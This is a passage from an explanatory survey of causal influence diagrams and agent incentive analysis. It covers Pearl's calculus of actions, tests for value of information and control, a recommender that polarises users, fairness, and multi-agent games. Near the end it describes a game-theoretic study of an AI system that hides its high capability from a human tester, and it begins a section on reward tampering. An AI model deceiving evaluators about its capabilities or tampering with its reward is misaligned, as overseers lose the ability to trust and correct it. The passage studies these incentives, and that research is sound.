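where *r* is whether it rained. The derivation uses two of the three rules in Pearl's calculus of actions. One allows him to ignore the action when calculating the chance of rain, since sprinklers do not affect rain. The other allows him to replace "turned on" with "seen on" once he knows whether it rained, because the season could mislead him only through the rain. Everything on the right then comes from passive records. If nobody recorded the rain either, the records would no longer settle the effect, since wet pavements on sprinkler days might be partly the work of the season.

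### The case against stopping at influence diagrams

Pearl set out his objection to influence diagrams in a 1994 paper, *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. In ordinary decision theory, he argues, an action is only a label for a probability distribution, so an analyst who knows the effects of action A and of action B still can't work out the effect of doing both. For a circuit with 20 switches, each of which an engineer may leave alone, force on or force off, the analyst would need a separate distribution for each of 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion.

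Influence diagrams avoid most of this by treating an action as one more variable. The analyst adds a node such as "squeezing the barometer" and asks how it affects the needle and the storm. Pearl accepts that this gives the right answer, but objects that someone must think of each action beforehand and add it to the diagram. He says it would be awkward to add a node to a circuit diagram for every component a repairer might replace, when anyone who understands the circuit can already work out what each replacement would do.

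This is the strongest part of Pearl's case, and it depends on his assumption that each elementary action "overrules just one mechanism while leaving the others unaltered". When the cheap barometer is swapped in, only the probabilities of the barometer given the pressure change in Kim's graph. In the graph that starts from the barometer, two sets of numbers have to change, although nothing has happened to the air. The barometer's probability of falling goes from 0.3 to 0.41, and the probability of low pressure after a fall drops from 1 to about 0.66. Both graphs described Kim's beliefs equally well before the swap, but only the causal one shows which of her numbers she can keep.

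*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* treats the independence of mechanisms as an assumption Pearl makes. This assumption can fail when a model leaves something out. If the lecturer makes attendance compulsory, the students who come unwillingly may learn less than the volunteers did, which would also change the function from attendance to marks. A defender of Pearl could fairly reply that the model needs another variable for willingness, but the lecturer may discover this only after her intervention has gone wrong.

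The two kinds of diagram are more alike than the argument implies. Pearl represents an intervention on a variable by adding a node that points into it. The node's values are "idle" and do(*x*) for each value *x* that someone might impose. A causal graph is shorthand for a diagram with one such node for every variable. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2016) argues, on the decision analysts' side, that influence diagrams can represent cause in general. In a footnote to the 1994 paper, Pearl says that most decision analysts already assume causal arrows in practice, despite what Howard and Matheson wrote, and that his method can "formalize and reinstate the causal reading of influence diagrams".

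Pearl's later comment in the journal *Decision Analysis*, *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), makes a different criticism, which concerns computation. Pearl attributes the original diagrams' small influence on research into automated reasoning to their lack of a formal basis for encoding independence and for efficient inference, which the later Bayesian networks had from the start.

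A structural causal model needs a function for every variable, including the lecturer's choice to go online, but it doesn't represent what she wants. With Pearl's method, an analyst can calculate what would follow if she chose differently, but to predict her choice, the analyst has to leave her function unspecified and add a utility for her to maximise.

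## The incentive view: the diagram predicts what a trained agent will seek

In Pearl's framework, Kim's choice of location is another variable determined by a function, and predicting it means working out that function from her goals. Everitt and colleagues do this for machine-learning systems by drawing a system's environment and training objective, then working out what a well-trained system would do. If well-trained systems behave otherwise, the analysis has failed, whereas a decision analyst's diagram for Kim can be right even if she ignores it.

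In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) notes that the same concepts apply to people but may suit AI systems better. Engineers train an AI system on an explicit objective function, whereas a person's behaviour fits one only loosely. The designers also chose the objective, so they don't have to elicit it in an interview, as Owen did with his executive. They can do the analysis before the system exists. Carey and colleagues see this as the main advantage for work on fairness, because it lets designers judge a whole training regime and not just one trained model at a time.

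### Filling in the diagram

The analysis starts from a causal influence diagram (CID), an influence diagram in which every arrow except the information links represents a causal relation. A **structural causal influence model** (SCIM, pronounced "skim") combines a CID with the functions and noise terms of a structural causal model. The decision has a noise term but no function, and each variable has finitely many possible values.

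The statistician Philip Dawid proposed such a model in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram".

Two ten-sided dice supply the randomness in Kim's party problem. The weather is sunny if the first die shows 1 to 4. The forecast is correct if the second die shows 1 to 8 and wrong otherwise. The value comes from her table of payoffs. Her location has no assigned function, only a noise term that she can use to choose at random.

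A policy supplies the function that the model lacks for the decision. If *F* is the set of functions in the model, adding the policy π gives *F* ∪ {π}, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model, so Pearl's interventions and counterfactuals apply to it. Suppose Kim follows her best policy, which is to hold the party in the garden after a sunny forecast and in the living room after a rainy one, and the dice show 3 and 5. The weather is sunny, the forecast is right, and she gets 100 in the garden. If we set the weather to rain and keep the same dice, the forecast becomes rainy, she moves the party to the living room and she gets 50.

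Heckerman and Shachter's diagrams could not be used for this last calculation, because they had to be causal only downstream of the decision, and the weather is upstream. Everitt and colleagues need causal arrows upstream too, because they want to know what an agent would have done in different circumstances.

### Which observations matter

An observation is *material* if the agent's best attainable expected utility falls when it loses that observation. Kim's forecast is material because her expected utility falls from 59.2 to 48 without it. To find the value of information for an unobserved variable, the analyst adds an information link from it to the decision and checks whether it is then material. With a link from the weather, Kim can reach 70, so observing the weather is worth 10.8 to her even though she already has the forecast. The method works only for variables not downstream of the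 decision, because a link from a downstream variable would create a loop.

The test on the arrows uses d-separation. Let *Uᴰ* be the utility nodes downstream of the decision *D*. An observation *X* is **nonrequisite** if

$$X \perp U^D \mid \big(\mathrm{Pa}(D) \cup \{D\}\big) \setminus \{X\}$$

that is, if the decision and the agent's other observations block every path from *X* to the utility it can affect. Otherwise *X* is **requisite**. Mr Jones's newspaper is nonrequisite and his weather forecast is requisite. A graph admits value of information for *X* if and only if *X* is requisite once the analyst has added a link from *X* to the decision.

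If every path is blocked, then given any decision and any values of the other observations, *X* does not affect the probability of any utility value. The agent can therefore do just as well without observing *X*. This makes the criterion **sound**, meaning that when it rules out an incentive for a graph, no choice of functions and probabilities on that graph produces one.

The criterion is also **complete**, meaning that it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the arrows alone. This is harder to prove because, even when an open path means that *X* can carry information about the utility, the information might never change the best decision. The imperfect exposure test, which was worth nothing to Howard and Matheson's regulator, is an example. For any graph with an open path, Everitt and colleagues choose functions under which an agent that cannot see *X* does strictly worse. They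 also found a gap in Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt, which had shown only that the utility could depend on *X*. Elias Bareinboim and co-authors independently proved completeness in 2020.

Everitt and colleagues prove that their tests for all four incentives are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Many machine-learning problems have that form. In supervised learning, the decision is the system's prediction. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a situation, picks one option and receives a reward. A long sequence of actions also counts as one decision if the analyst treats choosing the whole policy as the decision.

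Two of the other tests use the **minimal reduction**, a graph made by deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation. Mr Jones's graph loses the link from the newspaper, while Kim's stays the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining observations.

### Response incentives

A policy *responds* to a variable if setting that variable to some value would change the decision for at least one combination of noise values. A variable has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to it. Kim's only optimal policy responded to the weather when the dice showed 3 and 5, so the weather has a response incentive even though she never observes it.

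The condition covers every optimal policy because an agent may respond to something for no reason. If two locations were equally good, Kim could choose between them according to whether the newspaper had come. Her policy would still be optimal, but she would have no incentive to respond to the newspaper.

A graph admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to the decision. If there is no such path, changing *X* does not affect the inputs of an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to *X*. If there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues choose functions that send useful information along it, and every optimal policy has to use that information.

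Whether designers want a response incentive depends on the variable. For example, they want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button but may not want it to respond to a person's race.

### Grade prediction

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university trains the model for accuracy but does not want it to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. In the example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects their education, and education determines their grade, while gender affects none of these.

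The high school is requisite, but gender is not, because gender adds no information about the grade once the high school is known. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender and keeps the path from race through high school to the predicted grade, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

This matters for a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute if changing the attribute would not change the probability of any decision, given the person's actual attribute and everything the policy observed about them:

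$$P_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}, a) = P_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}, a)$$

Here *a* is the person's actual attribute, *a′* is a different one, and pa is what the policy observed.

In an invented example, students at school A go on to average 70, students at school B average 60, and the model predicts these averages. A ten-sided die decides each student's school. Students of one race go to school A if they roll 1 to 8, and students of another race go there if they roll 1 to 4. An applicant of the first race at school A must have rolled 1 to 8, so if she had been of the second race, she would have attended school A with probability one half. The model predicts 70 for her, but it would then have predicted 70 with probability one half and 60 otherwise. It is therefore counterfactually unfair, although race is not one of its inputs.

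Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Under Kusner and colleagues' weaker graphical condition, unfairness is possible wherever a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision, as it does in this example for both race and gender. A model could be unfair by gender, for instance through a quirk of training, but the objective creates no incentive for it to be.

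In the original design, race has a response incentive but no value of information, because the high school already provides any useful information that race could add. The university could remove the response incentive by hiding the high school from the model. The model would then have no useful information, so race would have value of information. If race leaked in through some unexpected correlation with the model's inputs, using it would improve the model's performance.

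Critics of counterfactual fairness argue that it counts too much as unfair. For example, Berkeley rejected women more often than men, partly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Silvia Chiappa argues that this part of the gap does not show unfairness by the university. A response incentive cannot separate fair paths from unfair ones, since a single path from a sensitive attribute such as gender to the decision is enough to create the incentive. Carey and colleagues leave for later work a version that distinguishes between paths.

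### Value of control

A variable has positive **value of control** if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that generates it:

$$\max_{\pi} E_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} E_\pi[U_g]$$

Here *g* is a soft intervention on the variable. If Kim could choose the rule for the weather, she would make it always sunny and get 100, a gain of 40.8.

Kim's forecast shows why the definition uses a soft intervention. If she could fix the forecast at "sunny" every day, she would learn nothing from it and would be back to 48. But if she could replace the forecaster's rule with one that always matched the weather, she would go from 59.2 to 70. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of path from a variable to the utility. A path through the decision gives an incentive for better information, and a path that avoids the decision gives an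 incentive for direct control. Kim's forecast has only a path through her decision, while the weather has both kinds.

A graph admits positive value of control for *X* if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to a utility node. If there is no such path, giving the agent any new rule for *X* leaves the arrows unchanged, so some optimal policy for the new problem uses only requisite observations. Under that policy *X* cannot affect the utility, so the policy would achieve the same expected utility with the old rule, and control of *X* has no value. Shachter's 1986 condition required only that some directed path lead from *X* to the utility. Mr Jones's newspaper meets that condition through his decision about the sprinkler, but it fails the newer test because the minimal reduction drops the link from the newspaper to that decision.

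Under the 2019 paper's definitions, an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control and an "observation incentive" on any variable with positive value of information. A year later, Carey and colleagues, including Everitt, objected that both definitions include things the agent cannot do. A chess program, for instance, would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, so it has an intervention incentive on that resignation even if none of its moves could cause it. A pilot would have an observation incentive on altitude even if the altimeter were permanently broken. Carey and colleagues proposed response incentives and control incentives to describe what shapes the agent's actual decision. The pilot with the broken altimeter has no response incentive on altitude, because no path leads from the altitude to the pilot's decision. The 2021 paper kept the older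 quantities under their traditional names and renamed the control incentive.

### Instrumental control incentives

An agent that controls a variable for a purpose needs both a means of influencing it and a use for that influence. To define an **instrumental control incentive**, Everitt and colleagues combine the two in a nested counterfactual. For some situation that the agent might observe, and some alternative decision *d*, every optimal policy π* must satisfy

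$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

On the left, the agent makes its usual decision, but *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence on *X* affects how well it does.

A graph admits this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If the decision has no path to *X*, then *X* has the same value whatever the agent does. If *X* has no path to a utility node, its value doesn't affect the utility. To show that a path from the decision through *X* to a utility node is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues let every variable on the path copy the one before it and set all other variables to zero. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if *X* had the value it takes when the agent chooses 0. This test does not need the minimal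 reduction, because a directed path from the decision that used an information link would lead back to the decision, and the graph has no cycles.

For Kim's party, the four tests give:

| Incentive | Test on the arrows | Weather | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Requisite, once linked to the decision | Yes, 10.8 | Yes, 11.2 |
| Response incentive | Path to the decision in the minimal reduction | Yes | Yes |
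| Value of control | Path to the utility in the minimal reduction | Yes, 40.8 | Yes, 10.8 |
| Instrumental control incentive | Path from the decision through the variable to the utility | No | No |

Kim would pay a good deal to change the weather, but nothing she can decide affects it.

### The recommender

Everitt and colleagues' other main example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user, with clicks as its utility. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and the user's clicks depend on both the posts and the resulting opinions. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

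Suppose that all users start out moderate and the system can show either political or apolitical posts. Political posts polarise half of the users. Polarised users click on a political post with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4. Everyone clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.5. Political posts therefore earn

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

clicks per post, and apolitical posts earn 0.5. The optimal policy is to show political posts.

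We can test for an instrumental control incentive by keeping the political posts but giving users the opinions they would have had after apolitical ones. Nobody is polarised, so the posts earn 0.4 instead of 0.6. The whole advantage of political posts comes from polarising people, and because the payoff changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions.

The system has no instrumental control incentive on the original opinions, because it acts after they have formed. Controlling them would be valuable, since its political posts would earn 0.8 if it could make every user polarised from the start. But only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to the utility.

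Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Political posts then earn 0.4 and apolitical posts earn 0.5, so the system shows apolitical posts. No path now leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so the graph no longer admits an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. The system still has such an incentive on the predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would like.

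The redesign works only if the predictions leave out the effect of changed opinions. If the engineers trained the prediction model on users who had already seen weeks of political posts, it would predict 0.6 for political posts, and the system would go back to showing them. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if an incentive on another leads to the same decisions. They suggest training the prediction model on users who each saw only one post.

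### Influence, intent and side effects

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses "not equal", so it also covers influence that the agent would rather not have. If we change the lecturer example so that each student who attends adds only 0.1 to the average mark, an offline lecture with 80 students gives 40 + 8 = 48. An online one with 50 students and the 5 marks from the recording gives 40 + 5 + 5 = 50, so she goes online. If she could go online and keep all 80 students, the average would be 53. Attendance has an instrumental control incentive, although the fall in attendance lowers the average by 3 marks and she would avoid it if she could.

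Carey's thesis compares the incentive with definitions of *intent*, which come closer to explaining why an agent acts. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that an agent intends to influence a variable if a worse policy would do as well as the chosen one when the influence on that variable was guaranteed. Carey calls this additive intent and adds a subtractive version, in which the chosen policy would do no better than the worse one if it lost its influence on the variable. By both tests, the lecturer does not intend to reduce attendance.

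The two tests give different answers for the recommender. If half of the users were going to become polarised anyway, political posts would still score higher than apolitical ones, 0.6 to 0.5, so the system has no additive intent to polarise users. If political posts could not polarise anyone, they would score only 0.4, less than apolitical posts, so the system does have subtractive intent. The subtractive test seems to fit this case better, since the system would have no reason to choose political posts without the polarisation. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so the arrows alone cannot distinguish them.

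An agent can also do harm as a side effect. Suppose that unpolarised users click on political posts with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. Under the redesigned reward, which depends on original opinions, political posts now beat apolitical ones by 0.55 to 0.5. The system shows political posts and polarises half of its users, even though it gains nothing from the polarisation and has no instrumental control incentive on it.

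The **impact incentive**, which Carey's thesis adds to the earlier list, covers this case. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a way of measuring distance between values of the variable, and a threshold *c*. The variable has an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, its average distance from the value it would have had under the baseline is greater than *c*. With apolitical posts as the baseline and a distance of 1 between "polarised" and "not polarised", the average distance is 0.5, so the incentive is present for any *c* below 0.5.

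A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if both the variable and some utility node are downstream of the decision. If the variable is not downstream, no policy can affect it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal agent need not change the variable from its baseline. The path from the decision to the utility node need not pass through the variable, so this test flags side effects as well as every variable flagged by the test for instrumental control incentives.

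The impact incentive depends on the baseline, which the graph does not specify. If the baseline were a rival site that already polarised half of its users in the same way, the recommender would have no impact incentive on opinions.

### What the analyst must already know

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show how strong an incentive is. Suppose the original reward is restored, unpolarised users click on political posts with probability 0.55, and political posts polarise only one user in a thousand. The system then gains 0.00025 clicks per post by polarising people, compared with 0.2 in the original example. The graph is the same, so by their method opinions still carry an instrumental control incentive. To judge whether the system is worth redesigning, an analyst needs the numbers as well as the graph.

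The analyst must also know the causal structure. The university's model has no incentive to respond to gender only because the diagram has no arrow from gender to education. If boys and girls at the same school received different teaching, the diagram would need that arrow, gender would become requisite, and the graph would admit a response incentive on it. Everitt and colleagues argue that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices about what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. This is true of the information links and the arrows into the reward, but the arrow from gender to education depends on facts about schools. Everitt and colleagues add that causal diagrams have trouble representing causal relations that change over time.

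Even when the structure is known, the result can depend on which part of a machine the analyst treats as the agent. Carey's example is a system that uses Q-learning, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. The system acts once, and its action affects the next state of its environment, which affects its reward. If the analyst draws the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on the path from decision to utility, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it. If the analyst draws only the component that picks the action, the utility node is the estimate itself. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears.

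Both diagrams describe the same machine, so any harm it does to its environment is the same. The criterion for an impact incentive gives the same result for both, because the next state and the utility are downstream of the decision in each. The criterion for an instrumental control incentive gives different results, so an analyst who uses it to declare a system safe is relying partly on where she chose to draw the agent.

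## Diagrams with several decisions and several agents

Kim chooses a location once, and the completeness proofs for the four incentive tests assume a single decision. Many AI systems act repeatedly, with different information each time, and often among other agents. An analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but the diagram then no longer shows which observation matters to which action.

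### A forgotten forecast

Suppose Kim reads the forecast in the morning but has forgotten it by the evening, when she chooses the location. In the morning she can put a red or a blue magnet on the fridge, which she sees in the evening. The diagram has a new decision node, *Magnet*, with an information link from *Forecast*. *Location* has an information link from *Magnet* but none from *Forecast*. Her payoffs are the same as before, and the forecast is right 80% of the time.

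A one-decision analysis holds every other variable's rule fixed. If Kim's evening rule is "porch, whatever the colour", the magnet changes nothing, so the forecast has no value for her morning decision. If her morning rule is "always red", she learns nothing from the magnet, so the porch is her best choice in the evening. Each rule is optimal given the other, and together they yield 48.

Kim does better if she changes both rules at once. She can use red for a sunny forecast and blue for a rainy one, then choose the garden on red and the living room on blue. This earns 59.2, so seeing the forecast before the morning decision is worth 11.2.

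The one-decision test on the arrows gets this case right, because the path *Forecast* ← *Weather* → *Value* is open. It goes wrong if Kim remembers the forecast, so that *Location* has links from both *Magnet* and *Forecast*. The forecast still passes the test for the magnet, since the path through the weather is open and the magnet leads to the value through the location. But Kim can learn nothing new from the magnet, so the forecast is worth nothing for that decision.

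### Solubility

If Kim remembers the forecast, she can work out her evening rule first, because the garden is best after a sunny forecast whatever the colours mean. If she has forgotten it, her best evening rule depends on the code she chose in the morning.

A diagram is **soluble** if its decisions can be put in an order such that the best rule for each one does not depend on the rules used at earlier ones. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen defined this condition in 2000, and Brian Milch and Daphne Koller call it *sufficient recall*. To test for it, the analyst gives each decision *Dⁱ* an extra parent Πⁱ, which stands for the rule used there. The diagram is soluble if some order *D¹*, …, *Dⁿ* satisfies, for every *i*,

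$$\{\Pi^1, \dots, \Pi^{i-1}\} \perp U(D^i) \mid \mathrm{Pa}(D^i) \cup \{D^i\}$$

where *U*(*Dⁱ*) is the set of utility nodes downstream of *Dⁱ*.

The diagram in which Kim forgets the forecast fails this test. The magnet is a collider and she sees it, which opens the path from the magnet's rule through the magnet, the forecast and the weather to the value. Putting the location first in the order does not help, because the location's rule affects the value directly. If she remembers the forecast, it blocks the path and the diagram is soluble.

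No forgetting guarantees that a diagram is soluble, but a diagram can also be soluble when an agent forgets things that no longer matter. For example, the diagram of a Markov decision process is soluble even if the agent sees only the current state.

### The complete test for value of information

Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete criterion for value of information in diagrams with several decisions. The analyst deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time, rechecking the remaining links after each deletion, until every link is requisite. The order of deletion does not affect the final graph. A soluble graph with an information link from a chance node *X* to a decision *D* admits value of information for *X* at *D* if and only if that link survives.

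In the version where Kim remembers the forecast, the analyst first deletes the link from the magnet to the location. The magnet then has no path to the value, so the link from the forecast to the magnet becomes nonrequisite too.

Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown that the test is sound. To prove completeness, van Merwijk and colleagues had to find functions for each surviving link that make the observation valuable. The one-decision proof rewards the agent for matching a random bit *x*, and the variables between the decision and the utility transmit its answer. If one of those variables is itself a decision, the agent does not have to transmit the answer there. If it can observe *x* at the later decision, it can match the bit then and does not need to observe *x* at the earlier one.

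They solve this by making the later decision a task that depends on the earlier one. In a simple version, a coin toss *x* picks one of two sealed envelopes, each containing a random bit. The agent opens one envelope. Then, knowing *x* and the bit it found, it names an envelope and states the bit inside. It scores one point if the stated bit is correct and another if it named envelope *x*.

If the agent sees *x* before opening an envelope, it opens the right one and scores 2. If it sees *x* only afterwards, it opens the wrong one half the time. When that happens, it does best to name envelope *x* and guess the contents, which scores 1.5 on average. Its expected score when it sees *x* afterwards is therefore 1.75, so seeing *x* first raises its expected score by 0.25.

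For larger graphs, van Merwijk and colleagues build a tree of such tasks, with one for each information link that another task relies on. They give each task its own copy of any shared variable and prove that this preserves value of information. They then argue backwards from the last decision, where the agent has to report what it observes. This forces the agent to do the same at the decision before, and so on back to *D*. The argument needs solubility because the best rule at a later decision must not depend on the rules used earlier.

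The theorem does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. Suppose an agent scores a point if its second choice matches its first. The link from the first choice to the second is requisite, but the agent loses nothing without it, because it can plan to choose the same option both times.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a robot that receives a suggested action from a human at each step. The links from the suggestions remain, so the robot can gain by observing them.

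### Games as diagrams

Koller and Milch extended influence diagrams to games. In a **multi-agent influence diagram** (MAID), each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent, and each agent maximises the expected sum of its own utilities. The usual solution is a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

A decision *D′* is **strategically relevant** to a decision *D* if changing the rule at *D′* can change which rule is best at *D*. To test this, much as for solubility, the analyst gives *D′* an extra parent that represents its rule, then checks whether an open path leads from that parent to the utilities that *D*'s owner can affect through *D*, given *D* and its observations. The **relevance graph** has a node for each decision and an arrow from *D′* to *D* whenever *D′* is strategically relevant to *D*.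 An agent has sufficient recall if the part of this graph containing its own decisions has no loop.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give the example of two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils an order quickly or slowly, and may break something if it is quick. Robot two sees how robot one moves and decides whether to patrol. A patrol repairs breakages but may get in robot one's way. Their average payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

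| Robot one | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Because robot two sees the move, it can choose its best response without knowing robot one's policy. Robot one needs to know robot two's policy, so the relevance graph has a single arrow, from robot two's decision to robot one's. The analyst can therefore solve robot two's decision first. Robot two should patrol after a quick move, which gives it 5 instead of 4, but not after a slow one, when staying put gives it 6 instead of 5. Robot one then gets 2 whether it moves quickly or slowly. If robot two sometimes makes mistakes, moving quickly is better for robot one, because a missed patrol after a quick move raises its payoff to 4, while an unnecessary patrol after a slow move lowers it to 1.

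The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which robot two always patrols and robot one is quick. It depends on a threat that robot two would have no reason to carry out, since it would lose a point by patrolling after a slow move. Solving the game in parts rules out this equilibrium.

The same method can save work when there is only one agent. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, split a model into an earlier and a later part that share a few "bridge" variables. If the later decisions and their observations d-separate the bridge from the later utilities, no earlier decision is strategically relevant to a later one. The analyst can then solve the later part once for each value of the bridge and use the results to solve the earlier part. If each part has 1,000 policies and the bridge has 10 values, the analyst checks about 11,000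 policies instead of a million.

In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer divides her money between two periods. Her savings are normally the only bridge between them. If spending a lot now makes the same spending less satisfying later, the bridge must also include what she spent, and she must know that amount when she makes her second choice. A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time. It can also represent how the agent forms its memories, whereas standard models of decisions under partial observation assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. They leave a version with several agents for future work.

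### When the other players know about an intervention

If the relevance graph has a loop, the decisions on it have to be solved together. Hammond and colleagues show this with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university, which costs them 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm sees whether they went, but not their temperament, and decides whether to hire them. The payoffs before university costs are:

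| Worker | Hired | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | worker 5, firm 3 | worker 0, firm −1 |
| Lazy | worker 5, firm −2 | worker 0, firm 0 |

The firm needs to know the worker's policy to judge what a degree indicates about temperament, and the worker needs to know the firm's policy to decide whether a degree is worth getting. If the firm cared only about the degree and not about temperament, the worker's policy would not be relevant to the firm's decision, and the game could be solved in parts.

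The original game has several equilibria. In one, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees, because its average payoff is 0.5 from hiring a random worker and -0.5 from rejecting one. The worker gets 5. In another, everyone goes to university because the firm hires people without degrees at most 60% of the time. The worker then gets 3.5 on average, which is 5 minus the average cost of university, 1.5. In a third, only some hard-working people go, and the worker gets 4.

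To study interventions, Hammond and colleagues define a **causal game**, a MAID whose arrows have causal meaning. It becomes a causal model once every agent has a policy. Adding functions and noise terms turns it into a **structural causal game**, which can also answer counterfactual questions. Unlike in the barometer model, the other players in a game may respond to an intervention. If they learn of it before choosing their policies, it changes the game they are playing; otherwise they keep their old policies.

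Suppose the government sends a random half of all workers to university and the rest do not go. If the firm knows this, it learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, so workers get 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 on average. If the firm does not know and keeps its policy from the equilibrium in which everyone goes to university, the workers who are sent get 3.5 on average and the others get at most 3, so the overall average is at most 3.25.

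Pearl assumes that an intervention overrides one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. This holds for the uninformed firm but not for the informed one, because the informed firm's hiring rule is also a mechanism in the model and changes in response to the lottery. Hammond and colleagues represent this response by adding nodes for the players' rules, as later work does in mechanised causal graphs.

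They also model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to ban home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. In the model, two firms each pay £206 to supply a policy that customers value at £296. Most customers will switch firms if they save at least £38, and the rest never switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and existing ones pay £244. The firms know about the ban before they set their prices, so Hammond and colleagues solve the game again under the new rule. The larger firm now charges everyone £288 and the smaller one £250, so customers' average gain falls from £52 to about £23.

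The firms do this because they would rather profit from customers who never switch than cut prices for everyone to attract new ones. If the regulator also removes the £38 switching cost, both firms charge £224 and each customer gains £72. Hammond and colleagues stress that the model is very simple, but it shows how a ban can backfire when firms adapt to it.

### When the players hold different models of the game

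Causal games assume that all players know the game and know that the others know it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The capability is high with probability 0.1, and the human can observe it directly. She gains 1 by deploying an honest system, loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one and gets 0 by deploying nothing. The system gets 1 if it is deployed and −1 if it is not.

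The system, however, believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and that the human can see only the system's report. In the game it imagines, the human gains 1 by deploying a system with low capability and loses 5 by deploying one with high capability. In one equilibrium of that game, the system always reports low capability and the human deploys it whenever it makes that report.

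In the real game, the human's best policy is to deploy the system only if its report is true, and the system's best response is to be honest, so it would always be deployed. If the system instead acts on its mistaken model, it hides its capability when that is high, and the human sees this and refuses to deploy it. The system's expected utility is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 instead of 1. This pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game, so an analyst who solved only one of the two diagrams would not predict it.

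Foxabbott and colleagues represent such cases with a set of diagrams, each paired with every agent's beliefs about which diagram in the set is the true one. The human is certain of the real diagram, while the system is certain of the imagined one and believes the human is too. Nash equilibria still exist under suitable conditions, but Foxabbott and colleagues consider them unrealistic because these equilibria are inconsistent with common knowledge of rationality. They propose limiting beliefs about beliefs to a finite depth. The analyst finds the best responses at the deepest level, then works upwards until every agent in the real game has a policy.

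### Which incentive tests carry over

Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the test for only one of the four incentives, value of information, to several decisions. They left value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives for later work. A year later, Hammond and colleagues described incentive analysis as limited to one agent and one decision, although the value-of-information result had already appeared. They made extending the analysis to several agents a priority.

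They warn that this will not be easy, because with several agents the value of information can be negative. A single agent can always ignore an observation, so observing more never makes its best result worse. In a game, the other players may change their behaviour if they know what an agent can see. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one of them locks her steering wheel and the other can see this, he has to swerve to avoid a crash. If she knows that he cannot see her wheel, she gains nothing by locking it, so he may be better off without the information.

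## Changing an agent's incentives by changing its diagram

If a diagram shows an unwanted incentive, the designers can try to remove it. To remove an instrumental control incentive on a variable, they must cut every directed path from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. Designers can seldom remove the causal effect that an arrow represents, but they can choose an objective under which the agent plans as if that effect didn't exist. Rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks is a simple example.

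### Reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over a series of actions. The reward usually comes from a computer program, which engineers may update as they notice mistakes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* when an agent would gain by interfering with that program instead of doing its task.

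In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at time *t* is

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

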